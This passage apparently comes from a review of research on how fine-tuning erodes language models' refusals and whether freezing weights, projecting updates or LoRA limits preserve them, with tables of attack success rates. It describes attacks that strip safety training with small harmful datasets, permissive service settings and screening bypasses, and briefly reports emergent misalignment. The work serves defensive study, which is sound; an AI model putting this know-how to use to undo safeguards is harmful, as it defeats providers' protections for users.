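### Removing the top directions

If learning harmful behavior relies on the top directions more than learning math does, removing those directions should make a model safer without losing much math accuracy. To test this, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples. In Llama-2 7B, this raised math accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. In Qwen-2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96.

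They then removed more and more of the top alignment directions from the finished update, and harmfulness and accuracy fell together. Removing random directions lowered harmfulness at a similar rate but reduced accuracy less, so targeting the alignment directions was worse than removing directions at random.

They also tried keeping only half of the directions in the mixed update. In Llama-2 7B, the top half and a random half gave identical results, with 25% accuracy and a harmfulness of 2.15. Both kept half of the gain in accuracy but less than a third of the added harm, which fits the earlier evidence that smaller updates do less damage. In Qwen-2.5 7B, accuracy was 75% with either half, but harmfulness was 1.60 with the top half and 1.48 with a random half.

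### Comparing the updates with each other

The alignment update might just be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore asked whether any two kinds of update share a region that could plausibly be about safety. For each update, they took the main directions and computed

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The columns of Q and R hold the k₁ and k₂ main directions of the two updates, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set lies within the span of the other. Even two random sets of 400 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.10.

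Safety training and harmful training push refusals in opposite directions, but reversing an update doesn't change the subspace it occupies. If refusals had their own subspace, the safety and harmful updates should overlap more than any other pair. They didn't in any layer of any of the five models. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the math and harmful updates overlapped most. With the researchers' own safety-tuned models, the math and safety updates overlapped most.

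This pattern could arise simply because the math and harmful updates started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training of the base model. That can't explain the result for the safety-tuned models, but their safety tuning barely worked, so it is weak evidence of where refusals are stored. It lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness from 4.27 to only 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's chat model.

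The main findings held up under several checks. They also appeared in a 1B Llama model safety-tuned with direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5 1.5B revealed no layer where this separated safety from learning. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed steady in the two smaller Qwen models, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%. The projections therefore hadn't broken the models or made them refuse everything.

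### Overlapping activations

Ponkshe and colleagues also ran 5,000 math prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections through the models, recorded the activations at each layer and applied the same overlap measure. Activations for math and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than activations for the two harmful collections overlapped with each other.

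A model may still be able to tell the prompts apart. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activations (1, 2) and (2, 1), and math prompts produce (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Both groups span the whole plane, so their overlap is 1, yet the sign of the first number separates them perfectly. The SaLoRA experiments found that simple classifiers can tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones in Llama 2's activations. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* reports that one dominant activation direction governs refusal in Llama 3 8B, with smaller directions for features such as role-playing.

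Ponkshe and colleagues accept that changing activations along such a direction can switch refusals on or off in a given model. They deny that this shows that there is a subspace that serves only safety and stays the same when the weights change. Anyone defending a model against fine-tuning needs that stability, because they have to choose the protected directions before training begins.

### Entanglement among individual weights

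The same doubt applies to methods that freeze weights. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran published methods for finding safety-critical weights or neurons on ten different sets of harmful requests and compared the resulting lists. For the methods of Wei and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues, between 28% and 72% of the weights or neurons on at least one list were on all ten. The overlap fell to between 14% and 37% when the researchers excluded those that also mattered for ordinary requests.

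Agreement among ten lists is a strict test, because ten random lists, each holding 1% of the weights, would share almost no weights. The searches therefore do find a shared core. But much of that core is also used for ordinary requests, and the rest depends heavily on which harmful requests the provider used.

Conflicts between gradients are weaker evidence. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for the customer's task and for safety oppose each other in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, but two unrelated gradients would do so about half the time.

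### Why shared directions don't rule out protection

Ponkshe and colleagues tested linear subspaces built in particular ways, in models with at most 7 billion weights. They note that safety might have a nonlinear structure that their method can't detect. Their removal test also differs from the four methods described earlier, none of which removes the alignment directions.

A larger gap is that they cut the update after training, so the model could not learn the task another way. Suppose that in the earlier model with two weights, whose tendency to refuse is 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂, the task score rises by as much as w₁ falls.

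| Method | Update | Task gain | Change in tendency to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (−2, −1) | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Remove the unsafe part afterwards | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Train within the safe direction | (−2, 1.5) | 2.0 | 0 |

The task and refusals are entangled because both depend on w₁. Removing the protected part of the update after training eliminates more than half of the task gain. But if the restriction applies during training, the model can still learn the whole task by continuing in the permitted direction, using w₂ to make up for the change in w₁. A real model, with billions of weights, may have many such alternatives. A defense therefore doesn't need a subspace that serves only safety, as long as the model can learn the task without the protected directions.

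Some results suggest that safety can be at least partly separated from other abilities. WSR-Tune, which applies its restrictions during training, made models safer, usually without lowering accuracy. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that after math training, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmful score of 3.6% with its subspace method, GuardSpace, compared with 14.4% with AsFT. Accuracy was also higher with GuardSpace, at 28.0% against 26.0%. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the results show a better trade-off between safety and accuracy than strict entanglement would allow.

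Projection could also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with entanglement. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, assume that safety does depend on a few sensitive directions and that harmless training starts out perpendicular to them. The gradient changes as the weights move, however, and the curvature of the task's loss can bend the path toward the sensitive directions. If it does, they prove that the damage early in training grows at least in proportion to

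λγ²t⁴,

where t is training time, λ measures how sharply safety falls along the sensitive directions and γ measures how strongly the path bends. Doubling the training time would multiply this minimum by 16.

The theorem describes unrestricted training, so it is a good argument against checking an update's direction only at the start and assuming the update will stay safe. It is less of a problem for a method that removes the sensitive directions from the update at every step, because the weights then can't drift along them. But other directions may become sensitive as the rest of the weights change.

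### Whether fine-tuning erases safety or displaces it

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, disagree more directly with the entanglement argument. They claim that safety occupies a functionally distinct region, which fine-tuning shifts but does not erase. They computed three chat models' losses on individual test examples before and after fine-tuning on Dolly, then correlated the two sets of losses for each model.

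| Model | Harmful set: LoRA | Harmful set: full fine-tuning | Dolly: LoRA | Dolly: full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.992 | 0.852 | 0.056 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.550 | 0.535 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.941 | 0.014 | 0.526 |

Losses on the harmful set, the 330 instructions that Qi and colleagues collected, kept almost the same pattern under both kinds of fine-tuning, while those on Dolly changed a lot. Bach and colleagues point out that correlations for code, medical questions and reading comprehension varied widely, from −0.47 to 0.86. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that training on Dolly preserves the pattern of losses on all unfamiliar text.

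But a correlation doesn't reflect a change that affects all examples alike. If three harmful texts have losses of 6, 8 and 10 before fine-tuning and 3, 4 and 5 afterwards, the correlation is 1, even though the model now assigns all three a much higher probability. The models did behave differently after LoRA fine-tuning, giving harmful answers to between 21% and 26% of AdvBench requests, compared with at most 1.4% before.

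The losses are also strangely high. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2's loss on the harmful set averaged 11.35, higher than the roughly 10.4 it would get by guessing evenly among its 32,000 word fragments. The losses may partly reflect how the researchers formatted the test examples.

Their restoration method is better evidence that refusals remain within easy reach. It changes the fine-tuned weights by

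Δθ = H⁻¹g,

where g is the direction that raises the loss on harmful examples fastest and H describes how the loss on ordinary data curves. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the change in directions where ordinary performance is sensitive. In Llama-3.1 8B, this cut harmful answers after LoRA fine-tuning from 25.5% to 3.0%, while GSM8K accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.5%. After full fine-tuning, it cut them from 42.0% to 10.5%, and in Llama-2 7B from 52.0% to 22.5%.

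The repair was incomplete. When attackers supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the restored Llama-3.1 model still complied 63.0% of the time, compared with 47.4% before any fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may fail when two goals share many parameters, as Ponkshe and colleagues say safety and general learning do.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that restoring safety can take even less. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until it refused every harmful request in their test, then ran full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, which raised attack success to 59.6%. Ten safety examples brought it back to 0%. Just starting the fine-tuned model's answer with an apology lowered it from 59.6% to 2.1%.

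Quick recovery is consistent with safety having survived but doesn't prove it. SN-Tune quickly taught a Llama 2 model with no prior safety training to refuse, so a model can probably relearn refusals just as quickly after losing them. The apology may also work because refusals usually follow apologies in ordinary text.

### How a few weights can break a shared mechanism

Wei and colleagues could stop refusals by deleting under 3% of the weights they examined. Safety could still be spread through the whole model, because a process that relies on shared parts can fail when a few parts specific to it are removed. Understanding a request and recognizing its harm take general abilities, but the weights that turn that recognition into a refusal may serve little else. Deleting them would then stop refusals and leave most other abilities intact.

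Guo and colleagues looked for the point of failure by converting the model's activations after each layer into scores for possible next words. In the safety-trained model, the score for words that begin a refusal rose through the later layers and overtook the score for words that begin an answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose, but the answer score rose earlier and higher.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score R is higher than its compliance score C, and that R is 5 and C is 3. Deleting the weights that produce R reduces it to 0, so the model complies. Fine-tuning can also make the model comply by raising C to 7 while R stays at 5. The deletion experiment would correctly identify the weights that produce R, but freezing them wouldn't have prevented this failure.

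Guo and colleagues place the failure near the output. After fine-tuning, the loss on refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix, while the loss on science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive. They also copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the gap between the refusal and compliance scores. This second result adds little support, because a model computes its next word directly from that activation, so copying it would restore most of the gap wherever the damage had occurred.

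The same 100 examples also lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.1% to 47.2%, so the damage wasn't limited to refusals. Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the task doesn't conflict with it. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the standard Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data, attack success was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Training a model to answer ordinary requests may be enough to raise C, and a provider can't freeze everything that contributes to C without also preventing the model from learning to give better answers.

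## Whether fine-tuning works around frozen weights

The deletion experiments by Wei and colleagues show that refusals depend on certain weights. Freezing those weights works only if they are also enough to produce refusals, however training changes the rest of the model.

Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is above 1, and two paths through the network contribute to that score. Path A adds 2 and path B adds nothing. Deleting A lowers the score to 0, so a deletion experiment would mark A as safety-critical and B as irrelevant. If a provider then freezes A, fine-tuning can still change B until it subtracts 1.5. The score falls to 0.5 and the model complies, even though every weight marked as safety-critical is unchanged.

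| Situation | Path A | Path B | Score | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| A deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Light training, nothing frozen | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 | No |
| Light training, A frozen | 2 | −0.6 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Longer training, A frozen | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | No |

Freezing A helps here when training is light, because changing both paths is then enough to stop refusals, but making the same change to B alone is not. The protection can fail with more training, so a researcher who tests only one amount of training could find either result.

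### Freezing Llama 2's safety-critical weights

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmless Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 AdvBench requests.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
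| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights cut attack success by more than half when fine-tuning used ten examples, but with a hundred examples the difference was five requests, which could be chance.

The larger freezes seem to have covered many weights that refusals share with other abilities, as well as those specific to safety. The shares in the table match freezing the top 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70% of weights by safety score in matrices that hold 96% of the model. If the weights were chosen this way, leaving the shared weights free is unlikely to be the main reason the freeze failed.

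Even the success with ten examples may have little to do with the frozen weights' role in safety. Freezing two-thirds of a model's weights slows its learning no matter which ones are frozen, and the test included no comparison with freezing an equal number of randomly chosen weights. The results also don't include how well the partly frozen models learned from the examples.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism, an idea they take from earlier work on toxicity in GPT-2. Path B is such a pathway. They didn't look for one inside the model, so their result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

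### Why other freezing tests look better

Li and Kim also trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and prevented most of the damage by freezing units. Freezing ordinary weights had some success in the WSR-Tune paper.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how hard each group trained its model. With nothing frozen, Wei and colleagues measured 94% attack success after training on 100 Alpaca examples. Qi and colleagues measured only 5.2% on AdvBench after training the same model on the full Alpaca dataset, so the two groups' training settings must have been very different. The number of examples is a poor guide to how much training changes a model. Guo and colleagues made five passes over 100 Alpaca examples at a fairly high learning rate, and attack success in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Li and Kim may have tested freezing at a training intensity where it still works, as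 in the fourth row of the first table, and Wei and colleagues at one where it has already failed.

How well freezing works also depends on the training data. If the examples show the model answering harmful requests, a model that learns them well stops refusing those requests. A freeze can succeed on such data only by keeping the model from learning it. Harmless data creates no such conflict, so success with it is weak evidence that a freeze will work on harmful data. Results also vary between models. Li and Kim's freezing prevented a much smaller share of the damage in Llama 3 than in Llama 2.

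### Where the damage goes when layers are frozen

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* varies the amount of harmful data within one setup and looks for the new pathway. The researchers removed refusals from six models by training LoRA adapters on harmful examples. They then ran each damaged model and its original on the same text, replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's for every word, and checked whether refusals came back.

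Restoring the original activations in early layers did not bring refusals back. At a certain depth, refusals returned almost all at once. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this happened at layer 15 of 32. The layers above it had changed too, but they still produced refusals when they received the original activations. The damage to refusals therefore seemed to lie at or below layer 15, which makes those layers the obvious ones to freeze.

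The researchers froze every layer up to roughly this depth in each model and repeated the attack. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. For four of the models, the table shows the range of refusal rates on AdvBench across training runs. Before the attack, each of the four refused at least 92% of the requests.

| Model and number of harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Upper layers frozen | Lower layers frozen, 100 examples |
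|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% | 0–1% |
| OLMo-2-7B, 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% | 0–2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% | 0% |
| Tulu-3-8B, 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

With few harmful examples, freezing the lower layers protected refusals better than freezing the same number of upper layers, so the location of the frozen layers mattered as well as their number. In Llama, the protection held at ten harmful examples but had collapsed by twenty-five. When five of a hundred training examples were harmful and the rest were ordinary instructions, the frozen Llama model still refused 74–92% of requests and learned from the ordinary examples. At fifteen harmful examples, it refused 8–14%. Against a hundred harmful examples, freezing the safety layers published for SPPFT worked no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in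 the model.

A search for refusal phrases misses some of the safety behavior that survived, because the attack removed the usual wording of a refusal without always producing a useful answer. Across the six models, the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase but that Llama Guard rated safe rose from 7% without freezing to 30% with freezing. One such answer, from Llama, repeated a request for a program to steal company data and added that this was highly illegal and unethical.

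To find out how the attack succeeded, the researchers repeated the activation test on the frozen models. In Llama with layers 0 to 17 frozen, copying the original model's activations into the attacked model at layer 15 no longer restored refusals, and neither did copying them at layer 18, 21 or 24. Refusals returned only when the activations were copied at layer 27 or 28. Copying in the other direction gave a consistent result. Activations from the attacked model's layer 28 cut the original model's refusals from at least 93% to zero, while those from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left them at 78–85%.

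The best available evidence that fine-tuning can work around a frozen region comes from comparing attacks with and without the lower layers frozen. In the unrestricted attack, the changes to the upper layers weren't enough by themselves to stop refusals. With the lower layers frozen, changes to the upper layers alone did stop them. As the researchers froze more of Llama, the total update shrank to 55% of its unrestricted size, but the average change to each matrix that training could still reach grew to 157% of its unrestricted size.

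The recovery point moved less in the other models. In OLMo-2-7B, it was at layer 15 or 18 before freezing and at layer 18 afterwards, just above the frozen layers. The researchers used only one harmful dataset, and they tried a full range of freezing depths only in Llama.

Freezing every layer except the last protected only some models. In four of the six, the attack still cut refusals to 13% or less, although Qwen's resulting answers were almost never harmful. The two OLMo models resisted the attack, and OLMo-2-13B refused 90–96% of requests and gave no answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe. But the researchers didn't test whether a model with one trainable layer could learn a customer's task. When only the first four layers were trainable, the attack succeeded on all six models, with refusals falling to 32% or less and at least half of the answers rated unsafe.

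### Whether to protect the last layers instead

Guo and colleagues place the damage near the output, because refusals became much more sensitive to weight changes in the last layer. Refusals became less sensitive to changes in most of the middle layers. The researchers also found that safety was concentrated in fewer directions than general knowledge. In Llama 3.1 before fine-tuning, the most sensitive direction in each matrix accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity on refusals, compared with 27% on science questions.

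Sensitivity shows where a change would have a large effect after training, but not which changes caused the failure, so it doesn't follow that freezing the last layers would prevent it. Guo and colleagues didn't test a freeze. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* included a control that froze the last 18 layers of the same Llama model during full fine-tuning on harmful examples. Refusals fell to between 0% and 1%, and Llama Guard rated at least 96% of the answers unsafe. Freezing the last layers might still help when the fine-tuning data is harmless, but neither group tried that.

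Guo and colleagues also argue that the model's internal recognition of harm survives fine-tuning and only its connection to the output breaks. The recognition probably does survive, but that may be only weak evidence about safety training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that a simple classifier could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones using the activations of attacked models. The classifier worked almost as well on base models that had never had safety training. Models seem to learn the distinction during pretraining, so its survival doesn't show that the part of safety training that produces refusals survives too.

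In the same work, Guo and colleagues compared LoRA at rank 32 with full fine-tuning on 100 and then 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples. This comparison gives a better idea of how long a restriction can last on such data.

| Model and method | Attack success, 100 examples | 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0 | 28.0 |
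| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5, full fine-tuning | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2 | 71.7 |

As in the two-path example, Llama with LoRA was well protected at first and much less so later, even though nobody was trying to remove its refusals. Qwen stayed far better protected. Full fine-tuning damaged general knowledge so badly that its settings look too aggressive for this data, so comparing LoRA with it probably overstates LoRA's advantage.

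### How training can curve toward sensitive weights

A small example shows how the curvature that Springer and colleagues describe can bend harmless training toward the weights that safety depends on.

In a simple example, a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero. The loss on the customer's task is −x − xy, and safety depends only on y. At the start, changing y doesn't affect the task loss, so training moves only x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the task loss through the term −xy, so training begins to raise y too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. If the loss of safety is 50y², it is about 12.5t⁴, the same fourth-power growth as in their theorem.

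The theorem assumes that safety depends sharply on only a few directions, that the task's gradient starts out nearly perpendicular to them, and that the gradient then turns toward them at some minimum rate. In the example, y is the sensitive direction, the first gradient points along x alone, and the term −xy then turns the gradient toward y.

The proof has two steps. With g for the task's gradient at the start and ∇g for the way it changes as the weights move, the path of training is approximately

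θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²(∇g)g.

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, by the second condition. The second term does have a component along them, by the third condition, so movement in those directions grows as t². Near the starting point, the loss of safety grows as the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴.

The result depends on several idealizations. It defines safety as the probability the model gives to ideal answers, rather than its refusal rate, and the main proof assumes that the original model already matches those answers perfectly. The result also assumes that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real fine-tuning uses finite steps and optimizers such as AdamW. It covers only a small region around the original weights.

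The two steps also don't fully establish the fourth power. The bound on safety loss includes an error term that grows with the cube of the distance moved, and early in training that distance is proportional to t. For very small t, an error of order t³ can be larger than a loss of order t⁴. This problem doesn't arise in the example because its safety loss is exactly 50y². Proving the law in general also requires showing that the error is small.

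Springer and colleagues tested the first condition but not the third. They used 100 safe answers to measure how sensitive each of a model's matrices was, and found that a few directions dominated. Some of this concentration is automatic, because 100 gradients can't span more than 100 directions. They didn't measure how the gradient turns, because that took too much computation, and their main experiments don't track safety loss over time to check whether it grows as the fourth power of time.

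The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen and Llama models on seven datasets and scored how far each finished update moved the weights along sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for most of the datasets that made the models more harmful, but with LoRA it didn't clearly track harmfulness. The score also grows with the square of the update's size, so it may partly reflect how far the weights moved overall. A provider can compute it only after fine-tuning, so it is a way to screen finished models rather than datasets.

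In the example, freezing y would work perfectly, because y would stay at zero while the task still improved through x. The theorem covers only unrestricted training, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning will work around weights that a provider has frozen. Springer and colleagues argue that fixed restrictions fail because the sensitive directions themselves shift as the model changes, but they treat this shift as a small correction in their proof and don't estimate how soon it would defeat a restriction. The evidence that fine-tuning can work around a freeze comes from the layer experiments.

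### How little capacity is enough

The fewer changes a model needs to stop refusing, the harder it is to give fine-tuning enough freedom to learn the task without also letting it work around the frozen weights. A rank-1 update, the smallest LoRA allows, has 8,192 trainable numbers for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, rank-1 adapters were enough to teach two reasoning models to refuse. Full fine-tuning of the larger model, by contrast, changed most matrices along many directions, with an effective rank of about 40 to 100. The smaller model's safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.03 lower with the adapters than with full fine-tuning. Adapters on only one of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer worked as well or better, and adapting only 16 middle layers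 worked nearly as well as adapting all layers.

For these models, if adding the rank-1 update BA to a matrix creates refusals, subtracting BA must remove them, and that is also a rank-1 update. This doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would find the second update, or that an equally small update could remove refusals from models whose developers used full fine-tuning for safety.

The attacks in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* come closer to that case. The researchers applied short harmful training to the attention matrices of four models, then removed the two largest directions from each matrix's update. The models went back to refusing between 76% and 100% of requests. Removing two random directions never restored refusal to more than 26%, although this also removed less of the update. Most of the damage therefore came from two directions per matrix.

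Blocking those two directions in advance would probably not be enough, because the attack uses a few directions when that is easiest but can use others. When the researchers trained Llama for longer, and on its feed-forward matrices too, removing the top two directions restored fewer refusals: 85% after one pass through the data and 34% after eight. In a version trained with a penalty that spread the update evenly over its 16 directions, removing the top two restored no refusals.

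Low-rank training can also change behavior far outside the subject of the training data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples from one narrow field starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated one of those experiments, keeping all of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's original weights frozen and training a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model score the answers. The share of answers that were coherent but badly misaligned rose sharply soon after training began.

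This kind of adapter is literally a path B, because it leaves every original weight unchanged. The adapter's rank was as low as possible, but the update wasn't necessarily small, because a scaling factor multiplied the adapter's output by 256.

The experiment's implications for refusals are less clear. Rao and colleagues also gave their models openly harmful requests and saw no strong change. But when Springer and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-3B on the same kind of data, risky financial advice, its harmfulness on AdvBench rose from 1.11 to 4.71 on a five-point scale, close to the 4.89 it reached after training on openly harmful examples. Their models were much smaller, which may explain the difference. Rao and colleagues warn that such results can depend on superficial features of the data. After they retrained their model on good advice, it seemed to resist a second round of bad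 advice, but that resistance largely disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones.

### An experiment that would settle the question

When a freeze fails, the existing tests don't show whether the researchers froze the wrong weights or whether any fine-tuning with enough freedom to be useful can get around a freeze. An experiment that repeats the freeze could distinguish between these explanations.

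A test of whether fine-tuning works around frozen weights would use several safety-trained models and harmless tasks with checkable answers. For each model, the researchers would choose a set of safety-critical weights before seeing the customer's data. They would then compare fine-tuning with no weights frozen, with the chosen set frozen, and with an equal number of random weights frozen in the same layers. They would train each version to the same task accuracy and then well past that point, testing its refusals regularly. If freezing the chosen weights preserved refusals no longer than freezing random ones, selecting safety-critical weights would have given no extra protection.

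If a model stopped refusing even though some of its weights were frozen, the researchers could find the changes responsible by resetting one group of trained weights at a time to its original values and seeing which resets brought refusals back. They would then add those weights to the frozen set and train again from the original model. In the two-path example, after finding that B had learned to cancel A, they would freeze B at its original values and check whether another path, C, learned to cancel A instead.

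If the process ended with a modest frozen set, lasting refusals and full task accuracy, then a provider could protect safety training by freezing weights, and earlier failures would have come from incomplete lists of weights. If the frozen set kept growing until the model could no longer learn the task, safety and the task would share too many weights for any freeze to work. The researchers would also have to test the final set on tasks they hadn't used to build it, since fine-tuning on other data may weaken safety through weights that were left unfrozen.

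Researchers should then fine-tune the same models on data with a rising share of harmful examples, including examples chosen by someone who knows which weights are frozen. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* recommends reporting the amount of harmful data at which a defense fails and the range in which it helps. For a customer with clean data, it would be more useful to know how much ordinary training the model can take before its refusals weaken.

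## What weight restrictions can do in fine-tuning services

A provider that trains the model on its own machines can enforce any restriction, because the customer has no other way to change the weights. Today's restrictions were not designed to protect refusals, and some providers are ending their fine-tuning services.

### What customers can change

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues used to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026. On July 2, it cut off those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, and their fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in the notice.

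In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), Microsoft employee davevoutila said that current customers could keep fine-tuning those two OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. According to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, Amazon's customers can no longer fine-tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which left the Bedrock service in September 2026.

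Most of the remaining services use or offer LoRA for reasons of cost and performance, and none of them gives safety as a reason. Google Cloud describes full fine-tuning as potentially better for complex tasks but more expensive to train and serve. Amazon's AWS cites faster training and lower compute costs. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, offers only LoRA, and the company's *LoRA Primer* calls the low rank itself "not terribly important".

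| Service | Method | Settings the customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini models | Adapters | Passes over the data, learning rate, adapter size (Google Cloud allows 1 to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Amazon, Nova models | LoRA or full on SageMaker | On Bedrock, passes, learning rate and its warm-up period |
| Thinking Machines, Tinker | LoRA only | Rank (32 by default), and whether to train the attention, feed-forward and output matrices |
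| Together AI | LoRA by default, full on request | Rank, and which parts of the model to train |

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* advises customers to choose an "adapter size", which appears to be LoRA's rank, based on the difficulty of the task and the amount of data. In Tinker, Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient* lets customers turn off training for whole types of weight matrix, and Together AI has a similar setting. These options help customers train efficiently, but a customer who wants to remove refusals can choose the most permissive ones.

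Some services also give customers the trained weights. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lets customers download them, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lets customers export tuned versions of models such as Llama and Qwen. A service's restriction on training doesn't apply when customers continue training elsewhere.

### A service that freezes safety-critical weights

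If a provider keeps a model's weights private and wants to freeze the safety-critical ones, it can search for them once, before any customer fine-tunes the model, and store the list. Every training job then leaves the listed weights unchanged.

Freezing individual weights is simple with full fine-tuning but awkward with LoRA, whose update BA changes nearly every entry of a matrix. The provider could set the entries of BA for frozen weights to zero, but the result would usually no longer have a low rank. For example, an update with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first. Freezing the top-left weight changes the rows to (0, 2) and (2, 4), which have rank 2. In a large matrix, the provider could have to store a much bigger update for each customer.

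That matters commercially because small adapters let many customers share one copy of the model. AWS offers on-demand use of customized Nova models only if they were tuned with parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA (*Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI*, 2025). Freezing whole layers avoids the problem because the provider can leave those layers without adapters.

A company with harmless data might want to fine-tune a model to tutor high school students. Judging roughly from Li and Kim's results with Llama 3 and Dolly, freezing some weights would make the tutor safer than full fine-tuning would, but much less safe than the original model. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the original model would give the worst kind of answer to about 30, the fully fine-tuned model to 372, and the model with the heavier freezing to 236.

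Freezing weights reduced the task performance of Li and Kim's models only slightly, but the models needed twice as many passes over the data. Google charges for the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the dataset multiplied by the number of passes, so the training bill would double under that pricing.

If the provider already uses LoRA, there is less damage to prevent. In the WSR-Tune developers' tests of Llama 3.1, freezing part of the adapter in new coordinates reduced harmful answers by 16 per 1,000 harmful requests, but also reduced correct answers by 13 per 1,000 task questions. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who will use the model.

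A customer with harmful intent can defeat the same service with a dataset of ordinary size. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for a tuning job, and in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a hundred harmful examples were enough to defeat layer freezing in all six models tested. A limit on dataset size low enough to rule out this attack would also turn away normal customers.

Freezing weights could still help if another control first removed most of the harmful examples. The frozen Llama model in that work kept most of its refusals when five of a hundred training examples were harmful, but lost most of them when fifteen were. The margin for error is therefore about ten examples in a hundred, at least for that model and dataset.

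### Screening the data and adding safety examples

Providers already screen uploaded training data. Microsoft says its Azure service checks for categories such as hate, self-harm and violence, and fails the training job if the content is too severe. However, Halawi and colleagues (2024) and Davies and colleagues (2025) showed that harmful training data can pass screening. A provider therefore can't assume that screening will keep the number of harmful examples low enough for freezing to work, and a capable attacker may get past both controls with the same dataset.

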